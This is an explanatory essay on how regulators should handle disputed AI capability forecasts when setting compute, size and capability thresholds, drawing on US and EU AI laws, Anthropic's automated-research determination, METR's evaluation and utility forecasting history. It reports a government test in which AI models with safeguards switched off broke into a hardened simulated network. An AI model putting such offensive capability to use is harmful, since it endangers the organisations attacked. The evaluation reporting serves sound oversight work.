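# How regulators should treat disputed AI capability forecasts when setting oversight thresholds

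## AI oversight thresholds and the forecasts inside them

An oversight threshold is a level above which a model or developer becomes subject to legal duties. In AI law, those duties include publishing a safety plan and reporting dangerous incidents to the government. Most fields of regulation use such thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study California's governor requested, gives the example of American banks, which the Federal Reserve scrutinizes more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets.

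No document records the harm an AI model might do the way a balance sheet records a bank's assets, and developers release new models faster than legislatures can amend statutes. Anyone who sets an AI oversight threshold therefore relies on capability forecasts, which are dated or probabilistic claims about what AI systems will be able to do, or how many of them will reach a given level. A forecast is disputed when informed experts still disagree about it after seeing the same public evidence. Telephone and electricity regulators have faced a similar difficulty with forecasts of demand and productivity for decades, and they have still had to issue binding numbers.

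### What a threshold can measure

A compute threshold counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A capability threshold depends on what tests or expert judgement show the model can do. A size threshold is based on the revenue, spending or headcount of the company behind the model. Bommasani and colleagues also consider impact thresholds, such as the number of users. The EU's law on online platforms already has one, set at 45 million monthly users.

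Capability thresholds come closest to what lawmakers worry about. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has several in its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. But nobody can test a model until it has been built, and people then have to agree on what the results mean. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

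Training compute is known much earlier. A common rule of thumb for large language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. A developer planning a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens can multiply these out and get 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP before training starts. That model would be over the European line and well under the American ones.

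Bommasani and colleagues give two reasons why developers should know early whether a law will cover them. Developers can then prepare, and some duties make sense only in advance. It is hard, for example, to demand good practice with training data from a company that discovers after release that its model was above the threshold. There are also fairly authoritative methods for counting compute, and outsiders who run or monitor data centres may be able to check a developer's figure, though only with access to the computing facilities. Such checks still matter because a company that alone decides whether a rule covers it may decide that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of this.

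Compute and, less obviously, company size are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters. Headcount or revenue would have been a poor guide to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that Bommasani and colleagues cite as proof that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. A size threshold alone could also cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues advised using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. American state lawmakers have since adopted a similar two-stage approach, but their second stage is based on revenue rather than the tests of risk and evidence of impact that Bommasani and colleagues suggested.

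### The lines in December 2026

Five sets of oversight thresholds matter most for the discussion below. Four are law, of which two are in effect now and two take effect at the start of 2027. The fifth is proposed in a bill in the US Congress.

| Rule | Compute line | Size line for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, creating a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk | None | In force |
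| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | "Large": revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All over 36 months | Proposed only |

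The European threshold differs from the others in how it works as well as in its level. It creates a rebuttable presumption, so a model above the threshold is covered unless its developer shows that it should not be. The EU AI Act calls the figure an "initial threshold" and lets the European Commission designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold was meant to catch. The American statutes make 10^26 FLOP part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside that definition whatever it can do. The EU amended its Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties on the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

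The EU and California also count computation differently, so their regulators could record different totals for the same model. The EU total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. The California Department of Technology's published definition for SB 53 covers the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data.

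A company's duties depend on which thresholds it has crossed. In California, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only developers above the $500 million threshold must also write, publish and follow a full framework for assessing catastrophic risk. New York has the same two tiers, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's compute threshold is identical to California's. In Illinois, the framework duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

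New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators then replaced this with California's revenue test, so a start-up with very high training costs and hardly any sales no longer counts as a large developer. The FRONTIER Act would combine spending and revenue tests, so such a company would escape its upper tiers as well. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes a clause barring states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the state thresholds in the table would have much less effect.

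### Three forecasts in one number

The training compute of a single model can be measured, but a legal threshold such as 10^26 operations works only if several predictions come true. None of the statutes sets out those predictions together.

One forecast inside a compute threshold is that training compute will keep tracking capability. The EU's drafters described cumulative training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and they expected that better algorithms and hardware would make it necessary to adjust the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list ways this link can weaken. Researchers find more efficient training methods. Developers shift computation from training to inference, the stage when a finished model responds to users, which a training threshold does not count. They also train small models on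 the output of large ones (distillation), which makes it unclear whose computation belongs in the total.

Anthropic's policy explains a definition with an example in which algorithmic efficiency triples in a year. The figure is not an estimate, but if efficiency did triple every year for three years, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The leading developers would probably use their efficiency gains to build stronger models and stay above 10^26. The models that fell below the thresholds would come from less advanced developers and have abilities that were at the frontier three years earlier.

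Whether that counts as a failure depends on the threshold's purpose, which is less clear in the laws than it looks. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models available, so the standard rises as those models improve. Under that definition, an old capability that has become cheap to reproduce may properly stop counting. California's statute also aims to cover models at the frontier, but it defines the catastrophe it is meant to prevent in fixed terms, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that could contribute to such an incident does not become safer because more advanced models exist.

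Lawmakers are also assuming that the threshold will cover a manageable number of models. It does now, because only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* relays projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. How much work those models would create for a regulator depends on the duty. California requires a transparency report for each model, so the number of reports grows with the number of models. Each company writes one risk framework, so 200 models from ten large developers would still mean ten frameworks to read. Estimating the workload therefore also requires a business forecast of how many firms will train such models and how many of those will pass $500 million in revenue.

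Then there is the assumption that danger begins somewhere near the line. Nothing in the unit of measurement supports it. An operation spent on training a video generator counts the same as one spent on a model that can plan a cyberattack, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that training compute also leaves out how developers distribute a model and how widely people adopt it, both of which affect the risk. The tenfold gap between the European and American lines gives some idea of how loosely the number is tied to any known point of danger. (The gap is not a pure disagreement about facts. "Systemic risk" in Europe is a broader idea than "catastrophic risk" in California, and a presumption that a developer can rebut may sensibly sit lower than a fixed definition.)

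A capability threshold would remove the first of these predictions, since tests would replace the proxy, but the other two would remain. Someone would still have to predict how many models will cross the threshold and judge how much ability is too much. If the rule is to give any warning, someone must also predict when a model will cross the threshold.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic provided an example in November 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed a form S-1, the prospectus that American securities law requires. The risks it described included a threshold from its safety policy concerning AI that speeds up AI research.

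Anthropic could meet that threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Alternatively, the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the compute, used three times as efficiently), a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

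Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, and said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerned the direction of the whole programme rather than a single model.

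There is a good argument for acting on forecasts. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished, so a safety rule that waits for them will lag behind the work it should govern. The observed evidence was also hard to interpret. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen a private version of that report, called it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that date. Nobody can measure the overall pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish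 1.97 from 2.

Outsiders can challenge the November determination much less than they could the 1.97 figure. Anthropic's filing did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. Zinner notes that the material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. Anthropic made the forecast, judged it against a threshold it had written itself, and kept most of the supporting material private. This is unsurprising for a voluntary policy, and the company did announce a result that brings it extra work. But a statute that used the words "observe or expect" would have to specify whose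 expectation counts and who may question it.

### Rate cases and price caps

Utility regulators have a procedure for handling disputed forecasts. In a rate case, the regulator sets a company's prices after hearing evidence from the company and its opponents. It first determines the revenue the company needs to cover operating costs, depreciation, taxes and a fair return on invested capital, then divides that by expected sales. For an electric utility, expected sales come from a forecast of demand, called a load forecast. The utility submits its own, which the regulator's staff can challenge. So can intervenors, which are outside parties, such as consumer groups or large industrial customers, with the right to give evidence and question witnesses. If the company needs $500 million and the regulator accepts a forecast of 5 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If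 customers then buy 5.5 billion, the company collects $550 million. Unless the rules make it return the extra $50 million, it keeps whatever is left after paying to supply the additional power. The company therefore tends to gain from a low forecast and its customers from a high one, as all the parties know.

A price cap needs a longer-range forecast. The regulator lets prices rise each year by inflation minus X, where X (the "X-factor") is the productivity growth it expects from the company, and keeps the formula in place for a term of several years. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, prices may rise by 1%. The scheme is meant to reward cutting costs, so a company that improves faster than X keeps the extra profit until the term ends. But if the regulator sets X at 2% when the company could easily have achieved 4%, the company's profit margin widens every year at its customers' expense. If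 the regulator sets X too high, the company may run short of money to maintain the network.

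## What experts dispute about AI capability forecasts

When people call the forecast behind an AI threshold "disputed", they may mean that experts disagree about how much compute went into today's models, how fast the largest training runs will grow, how much capability a given amount of compute produces, or whether that capability leads to harm. Evidence that would settle one of these disputes is often useless for another. For example, a developer's training records show how large its model is, but not whether the model would help anyone make a weapon.

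### How large today's models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. It found 33 and listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025.

Of the 33 estimates, nine are labelled "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". For most of the nine, the developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so Epoch could multiply them to estimate training compute. For many of the others, Epoch estimated compute from test scores. It used models with known training compute to fit a curve for each benchmark relating score to compute, then read off the compute that would explain the new model's score. To check the method, Epoch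 hid the true figures for known models and estimated them in the same way. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

Close to a threshold, an error of that size changes whether a rule applies to a model. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch's range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, on both sides of the American threshold. The method does not work for reasoning models, which use extra computation before answering, because that computation raises their scores without adding to the training total. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, but includes them because of their performance and the hardware OpenAI had available.

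Some of the uncertainty is only about what to count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every released variant would get a longer list. The law can settle what to count with a definition, and it can settle most of the remaining uncertainty by requiring developers to report their total training compute. Outsiders have to estimate these totals because frontier developers have been publishing fewer training details, but a regulator who can demand the figures doesn't need to choose between the estimates.

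### How many models will cross the line

Two studies from spring 2025 forecast the future number of AI models in different ways. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started with all the computation the world will devote to AI and divided it up. Past training runs suggested that this total would grow by a factor of 6.3 a year, while an analysis of chip supply and use suggested 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which they acknowledge is a subjective choice, and got (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or about 4.1.

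They then assumed that 40% of this compute would be used to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model each year would use between 5% and 50% of the training total. They divided the compute among size classes according to the historical pattern, in which each class receives roughly ten times as much in total as the class of models a tenth the size. They drew models at random from each class until its compute ran out, counted those above each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

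Epoch AI began with the largest training run instead. It estimated that run's compute by multiplying the expected cost of the computing cluster by the performance each dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release each year and how close in size they would be to the largest. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which requires a $200 billion cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the frontier. The aggressive scenario has a $1 trillion cluster and 56 such models in 2030. Epoch originally assumed $300 billion and $2 trillion for the median and aggressive scenarios, but cut both after working out how much electricity the clusters would need.

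The two forecasts for the American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, line up as follows.

| Date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) | Epoch AI: conservative / median / aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 24 (12 to 38) | 10 / 30 / 80 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 (27 to 81) | median 80 |
| Start of 2029 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| Start of 2030 | | 61 / 235 / 528 |

The projections that Crowell & Moring relayed match Epoch's median scenario. A legislator who saw only those projections would not know that, in the same study, Epoch also considered 10 and 80 plausible for 2027.

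The medians for the start of 2027 are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies extrapolate from the same Epoch database. A year later they have already separated. Epoch's median of 80 is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's range for that date, and their own median takes another year to get there. (They also found that a threshold set relative to the largest existing model would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.)

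Small differences in the growth rate have large effects. If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) months. That is about 23 months at 3.4 times a year, 18 months at 4.6 and 15 months at 6.3. Over four years, the same three rates multiply the largest run by about 134, 448 and 1,575, so the highest result is about twelve times the lowest. The comparison is illustrative, because only the 4.6 figure was an estimate for the largest run, while the other two describe total compute.

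Experts dispute more than how fast computing will grow. When Epoch AI varied the inputs to its forecast one at a time, hardware efficiency and the length of training runs made little difference to the number of models above 10^26. In the first few years, the count depended most on how many models came close to the largest one. That is mainly a question about competition, and chip engineers have no special knowledge of how many companies will still be competing in 2028.

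Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. This was an easy test because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Their figure of 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 was also close to the 24 on record, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its recorded value.

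An older projection from Epoch AI is a fairer test. Epoch calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model in its database to pass that level, xAI's Grok-3, came out slightly late, in February 2025, but its estimated training compute was well above it, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

More recent evidence on the inputs is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is close to the chip-supply assumption behind the 3.4 estimate. Individual companies can grow faster, however, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. That trend may be ending, which Epoch AI says could slow overall growth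 after 2027.

Nobody outside the companies can count the models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3's. Because spending is rising so fast, developers are much more likely to have stopped publishing their totals than to have stopped building larger models. If the median forecasts are right, 24 to 30 models will be above the American threshold when the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, several times the number that anyone can document. Regulators who collected the training totals could check the accuracy of both forecasts that month.

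### How much capability compute buys

Even a perfect forecast of training compute would not be enough to predict what models trained with that compute could do. Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At the low end, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in three years, still above the European threshold of 10^25. At the high end, it would need about 6.7 × 10^23, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold.

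Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted several types of curve to each measure and compared how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, for which its method of inferring training compute from test scores fails.

Individual tests can go from very hard to useless in little more than a year. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. A capability threshold based on that score would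 have looked remote in 2025 but would not have distinguished between frontier models 14 months later.

Forecasters who follow the field closely have also been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By Mowshowitz's account, the evaluators at METR had not expected substantial acceleration either until they looked at Anthropic. Epoch erred in the other direction, as its date for the first 10^26 model was a little early. But a regulator who relied on cautious expert forecasts of capability would recently have underestimated it.

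### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside look at whether AI is speeding up AI research, and it is directly relevant to how well compute tracks capability. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, training compute and staffing. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

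The public part of the case rests on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

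METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but said other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Some readers of the report doubt that explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI research assistants then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's doubling, in late 2025, may reflect the same one-off improvement in training. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the data quite well.

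Which of these readings is right matters a good deal for a threshold. If a new training method caused the change, progress should settle at a faster but steady pace, whereas if AI research assistance caused it, the pace may keep rising because better models will produce still better models. A year of benchmark scores can't easily separate the two explanations, and Anthropic redacted METR's further reasons for crediting AI from the report. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, so access to the private data would narrow this dispute but not end it.

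In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through what a doubling would imply if METR is right about the cause. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. In the earlier example, a year at twice the normal pace meant an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples that year, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three years of normal efficiency gains in one.

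The effect on researchers has to be larger still, because finding more efficient methods takes computing time for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that computing time does not speed up, so tripling the pace of discovery takes 3², or nine, times as much effective labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. The estimate rises to perhaps ten if each new idea is harder to find than the last, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

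The factor of 27 matters most for a compute threshold. It would cut the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP today to 3.7 × 10^24 in one year, instead of the three years in the earlier example. Only Anthropic would benefit until the methods spread to competitors.

METR also criticised how Anthropic had described its own position. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support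 its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

As far as the public evidence shows, none of these statements was false. But "less than two" only places a number on one side of a threshold. When the uncertainty is this wide, that is of little use to a regulator, who needs the estimate and its range.

### Whether capability leads to harm

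In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though METR thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. A model can be more capable than expected without being more dangerous than expected, and people disagree most about how closely capability and danger are linked.

Two experiments from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, represented a company with hardened systems and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never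 done. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the other experiment, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

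Advocates of a low threshold will cite the network test because it shows what a model can do when nothing blocks it, and safeguards can fail or be removed. Those who favor a high threshold will cite the trial, which measured what people accomplished with a model's help and found that good advice did not make up for a lack of practical laboratory skill.

Both are using their evidence fairly, but the results don't contradict each other. In the network test the model acted alone on a computer, while in the laboratory trial people had to carry out physical work. The models also came from different generations. A company with an active security team might have stopped the attack, and a trial of 153 people could miss a modest benefit from AI. The network test therefore provides little evidence about biological weapons, and the laboratory trial provides little about cyberattacks or about what the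 models of December 2026 could teach a novice. A single compute threshold has to cover both dangers, which is one reason the argument about where to set it remains unresolved.

Records of harm would be better evidence than either experiment, but they are hard to collect and slow to interpret. In polls for Epoch AI, the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise between June and September 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That counts against the most alarming predictions for those three months. The polls did not cover attacks on companies or power grids, and they may have been too early, because the safeguards on the leading models don't apply to the models that follow them. Epoch also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models in cyber capability by six or seven months. An attacker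 who can't get past a leading developer's safeguards may only have to wait that long for a comparable model without them.

Better evidence takes time. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, more than six months after the release of the models they had tested. A regulator who required such a trial before moving a threshold would always be ruling on an earlier generation of models.

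## How forecasts fared in telecom and utility regulation, and how far the comparison holds

Utility planners can't wait for conclusive evidence either, because a power station takes years to build. They commit money based on a demand forecast, and years later they can compare it with metered demand. Telecom regulators have a similar record of forecasts and outcomes, though it is harder to interpret.

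### Electricity since the 1970s

In the 1970s the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, combined the forecasts of individual utilities and regions into a national forecast of electricity demand. Nelson and Peck (1985) found in *The NERC Fan* that these forecasts were systematically too high. Each new forecast started from a lower level of demand than planners had expected and projected slower growth than the one before, so on a graph the successive forecasts spread out like the ribs of a fan.

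Another retrospective, *NERC summary load forecasts*, covers 1974 to 1983 and suggests some reasons the forecasts were too high. The economy slowed unexpectedly, and planners either thought high electricity prices were temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. If planners were wrong only about prices, their model of demand may have been sound, but if they misjudged customers, they would have forecast too much demand even with perfect knowledge of future prices.

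A small error in a forecast growth rate becomes a large error in forecast demand over the time it takes to plan and build a plant. Demand that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years, while at 3% it rises by only about a third. A utility that built for 7% growth and got 3% would then have nearly 50% more capacity than it needed.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State, started five nuclear plants in the 1970s, when planners expected the region's demand to keep growing fast, but finished only one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, at the time the largest municipal bond default in American history. The forecasts were one cause. Construction costs also ran far over budget, and the state's supreme court released local utilities from contracts that required them to pay for the two plants even if the plants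 never produced power. But those utilities are unlikely to have signed the contracts without expecting to need the electricity.

More detailed figures exist for a later period. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, compared the long-range plans that 12 utilities in the western United States filed between 2003 and 2007 with what customers used up to 2014. Eleven of the 12 had overestimated growth in energy use. The planners expected between 0.6% and 2.6% a year, and actual growth averaged close to zero. These five utilities show the spread:

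| Utility | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Error in total energy over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | 19% too high |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 2.2% | -1.4% | 7% too high |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6% too high |
| Puget Sound Energy | 1.7% | -0.2% | 1% too high |
| NorthWestern Energy | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2% too low |

In the last column, overestimates in some years cancel out underestimates in others, which is presumably how Puget Sound came within 1% of the total while getting the direction of the trend wrong. Accuracy also depends on which quantity is measured. Sierra Pacific, another of the 12, overestimated energy use by 12% but forecast only half the actual growth in peak demand, the highest load it has to serve at any one moment (1.7% a year forecast, 3.4% actual).

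The recession that began in 2008 explains much of this, and few people would blame a forecaster in 2005 for missing it. The later plans are harder to excuse. In 2009 Avista, one of the utilities with the largest errors, projected sales growth of 1.7% a year for two decades, assuming the recession would end by 2011. Its 2011 plan kept that assumption, but Avista did not report until 2015 that population and employment in its area had begun to recover. Other utilities also lowered their forecasts and still overestimated demand.

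Large customers made forecasting harder. Carvallo and colleagues found that utilities with more industrial sales generally made larger errors, and pointed out that factories often tell a utility when they plan to arrive or expand but rarely when they are about to close. (Data centres now pose the same problem, which is why some utilities ask them for deposits.)

Utilities use these plans to decide which plants to build and how much power to buy. Together, the 12 added about as much capacity as they had planned, although demand fell well short of their forecasts. Some of the new capacity replaced plants they were retiring. Most of the utilities had tested their plans against lower demand, but they generally did not explain in the plans what they would do if it occurred. Carvallo and colleagues concluded that utilities should prioritize managing uncertainty over building more complex forecasting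 models.

### The spectrum shortage of 2014

Mobile networks need radio spectrum, which regulators license in blocks measured in megahertz (MHz). In October 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, forecast in *Mobile Broadband* (2010) that carriers would be 275 MHz short by 2014. It published the paper to support its earlier recommendation to make another 300 MHz available for mobile use within five years.

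The calculation is short. The FCC averaged three forecasts, from the equipment maker Cisco and the research firms Coda Research and Yankee Group, and got 35-fold growth in mobile data from 2009 to 2014. It assumed that carriers would have 1.4 times as many cell sites by then and that each megahertz would carry twice as much data. Dividing 35 by 1.4 and then by 2 leaves 12.5. The FCC took 170 MHz as the amount in use in 2009, a third of it for data and the rest for voice, and expected voice to stay constant. In 2014 carriers would therefore need

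(12.5 × 1/3 + 2/3) × 170 ≈ 822 MHz,

and they had 547.

The three forecasts ranged from 23-fold traffic growth (Yankee Group) to 47-fold (Cisco). The same formula gives a shortage of about 37 MHz with the lowest forecast and about 520 MHz with the highest. The shortage estimates differ fourteenfold, even though the traffic forecasts differ only twofold, because the shortage is the difference between two large numbers. The FCC wrote that it was not trying to reach a definitive figure. It also thought its forecast was more likely to be too low than too high, although it had not directly considered how much phone traffic would move to Wi-Fi.

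CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, later praised the forecast's accuracy. Its *FCC Mobile Data Demand Projections from 2010 for 2014 Remarkably Accurate* compared a projection of 562 petabytes a month with an actual figure of 563. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) But the FCC paper gave growth only as multiples of 2009 traffic. Brattle's *Substantial Licensed Spectrum Deficit (2015-2019)* explains that the 562 comes from applying the FCC's growth rate to Cisco's 2009 figure for North America, and that the 563 is Cisco's figure for 2014. Cisco therefore supplied the starting point, one of the three forecasts and the actual figure for 2014.

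The analyst Tim Farrar objected to this comparison in TMF Associates' *I come to bury Caesar not to praise him* (2015) and cited much lower traffic totals. CIO's *Study disputes predictions coming spectrum crunch* gives a growth figure for 2012, and Farrar gives figures for 2013 and 2014. The FCC's averages imply the following forecasts for those three years.

| Year | Growth implied by the FCC's forecast | Reported growth |
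|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 103% | 69% |
| 2013 | 82% | 120% |
| 2014 | 61% | 26% |

The forecast implies that traffic would multiply by 5.9 over the three years, while the reported rates multiply it by about 4.7, roughly a fifth less. That is a respectable result for such a fast-growing quantity, but much less close than 562 against 563.

The forecast of a spectrum shortage was less accurate than the forecast of traffic. By CTIA's count, regulators had released only 135 of the promised 300 MHz, so by the FCC's calculations carriers should have been about 140 MHz short. *Overestimating Wireless Demand* (Mehta and Musey, 2015) found that carriers had handled the growth in traffic without using any significant amount of spectrum allocated after a 2008 auction, and that much of the spectrum they already held was barely in use.

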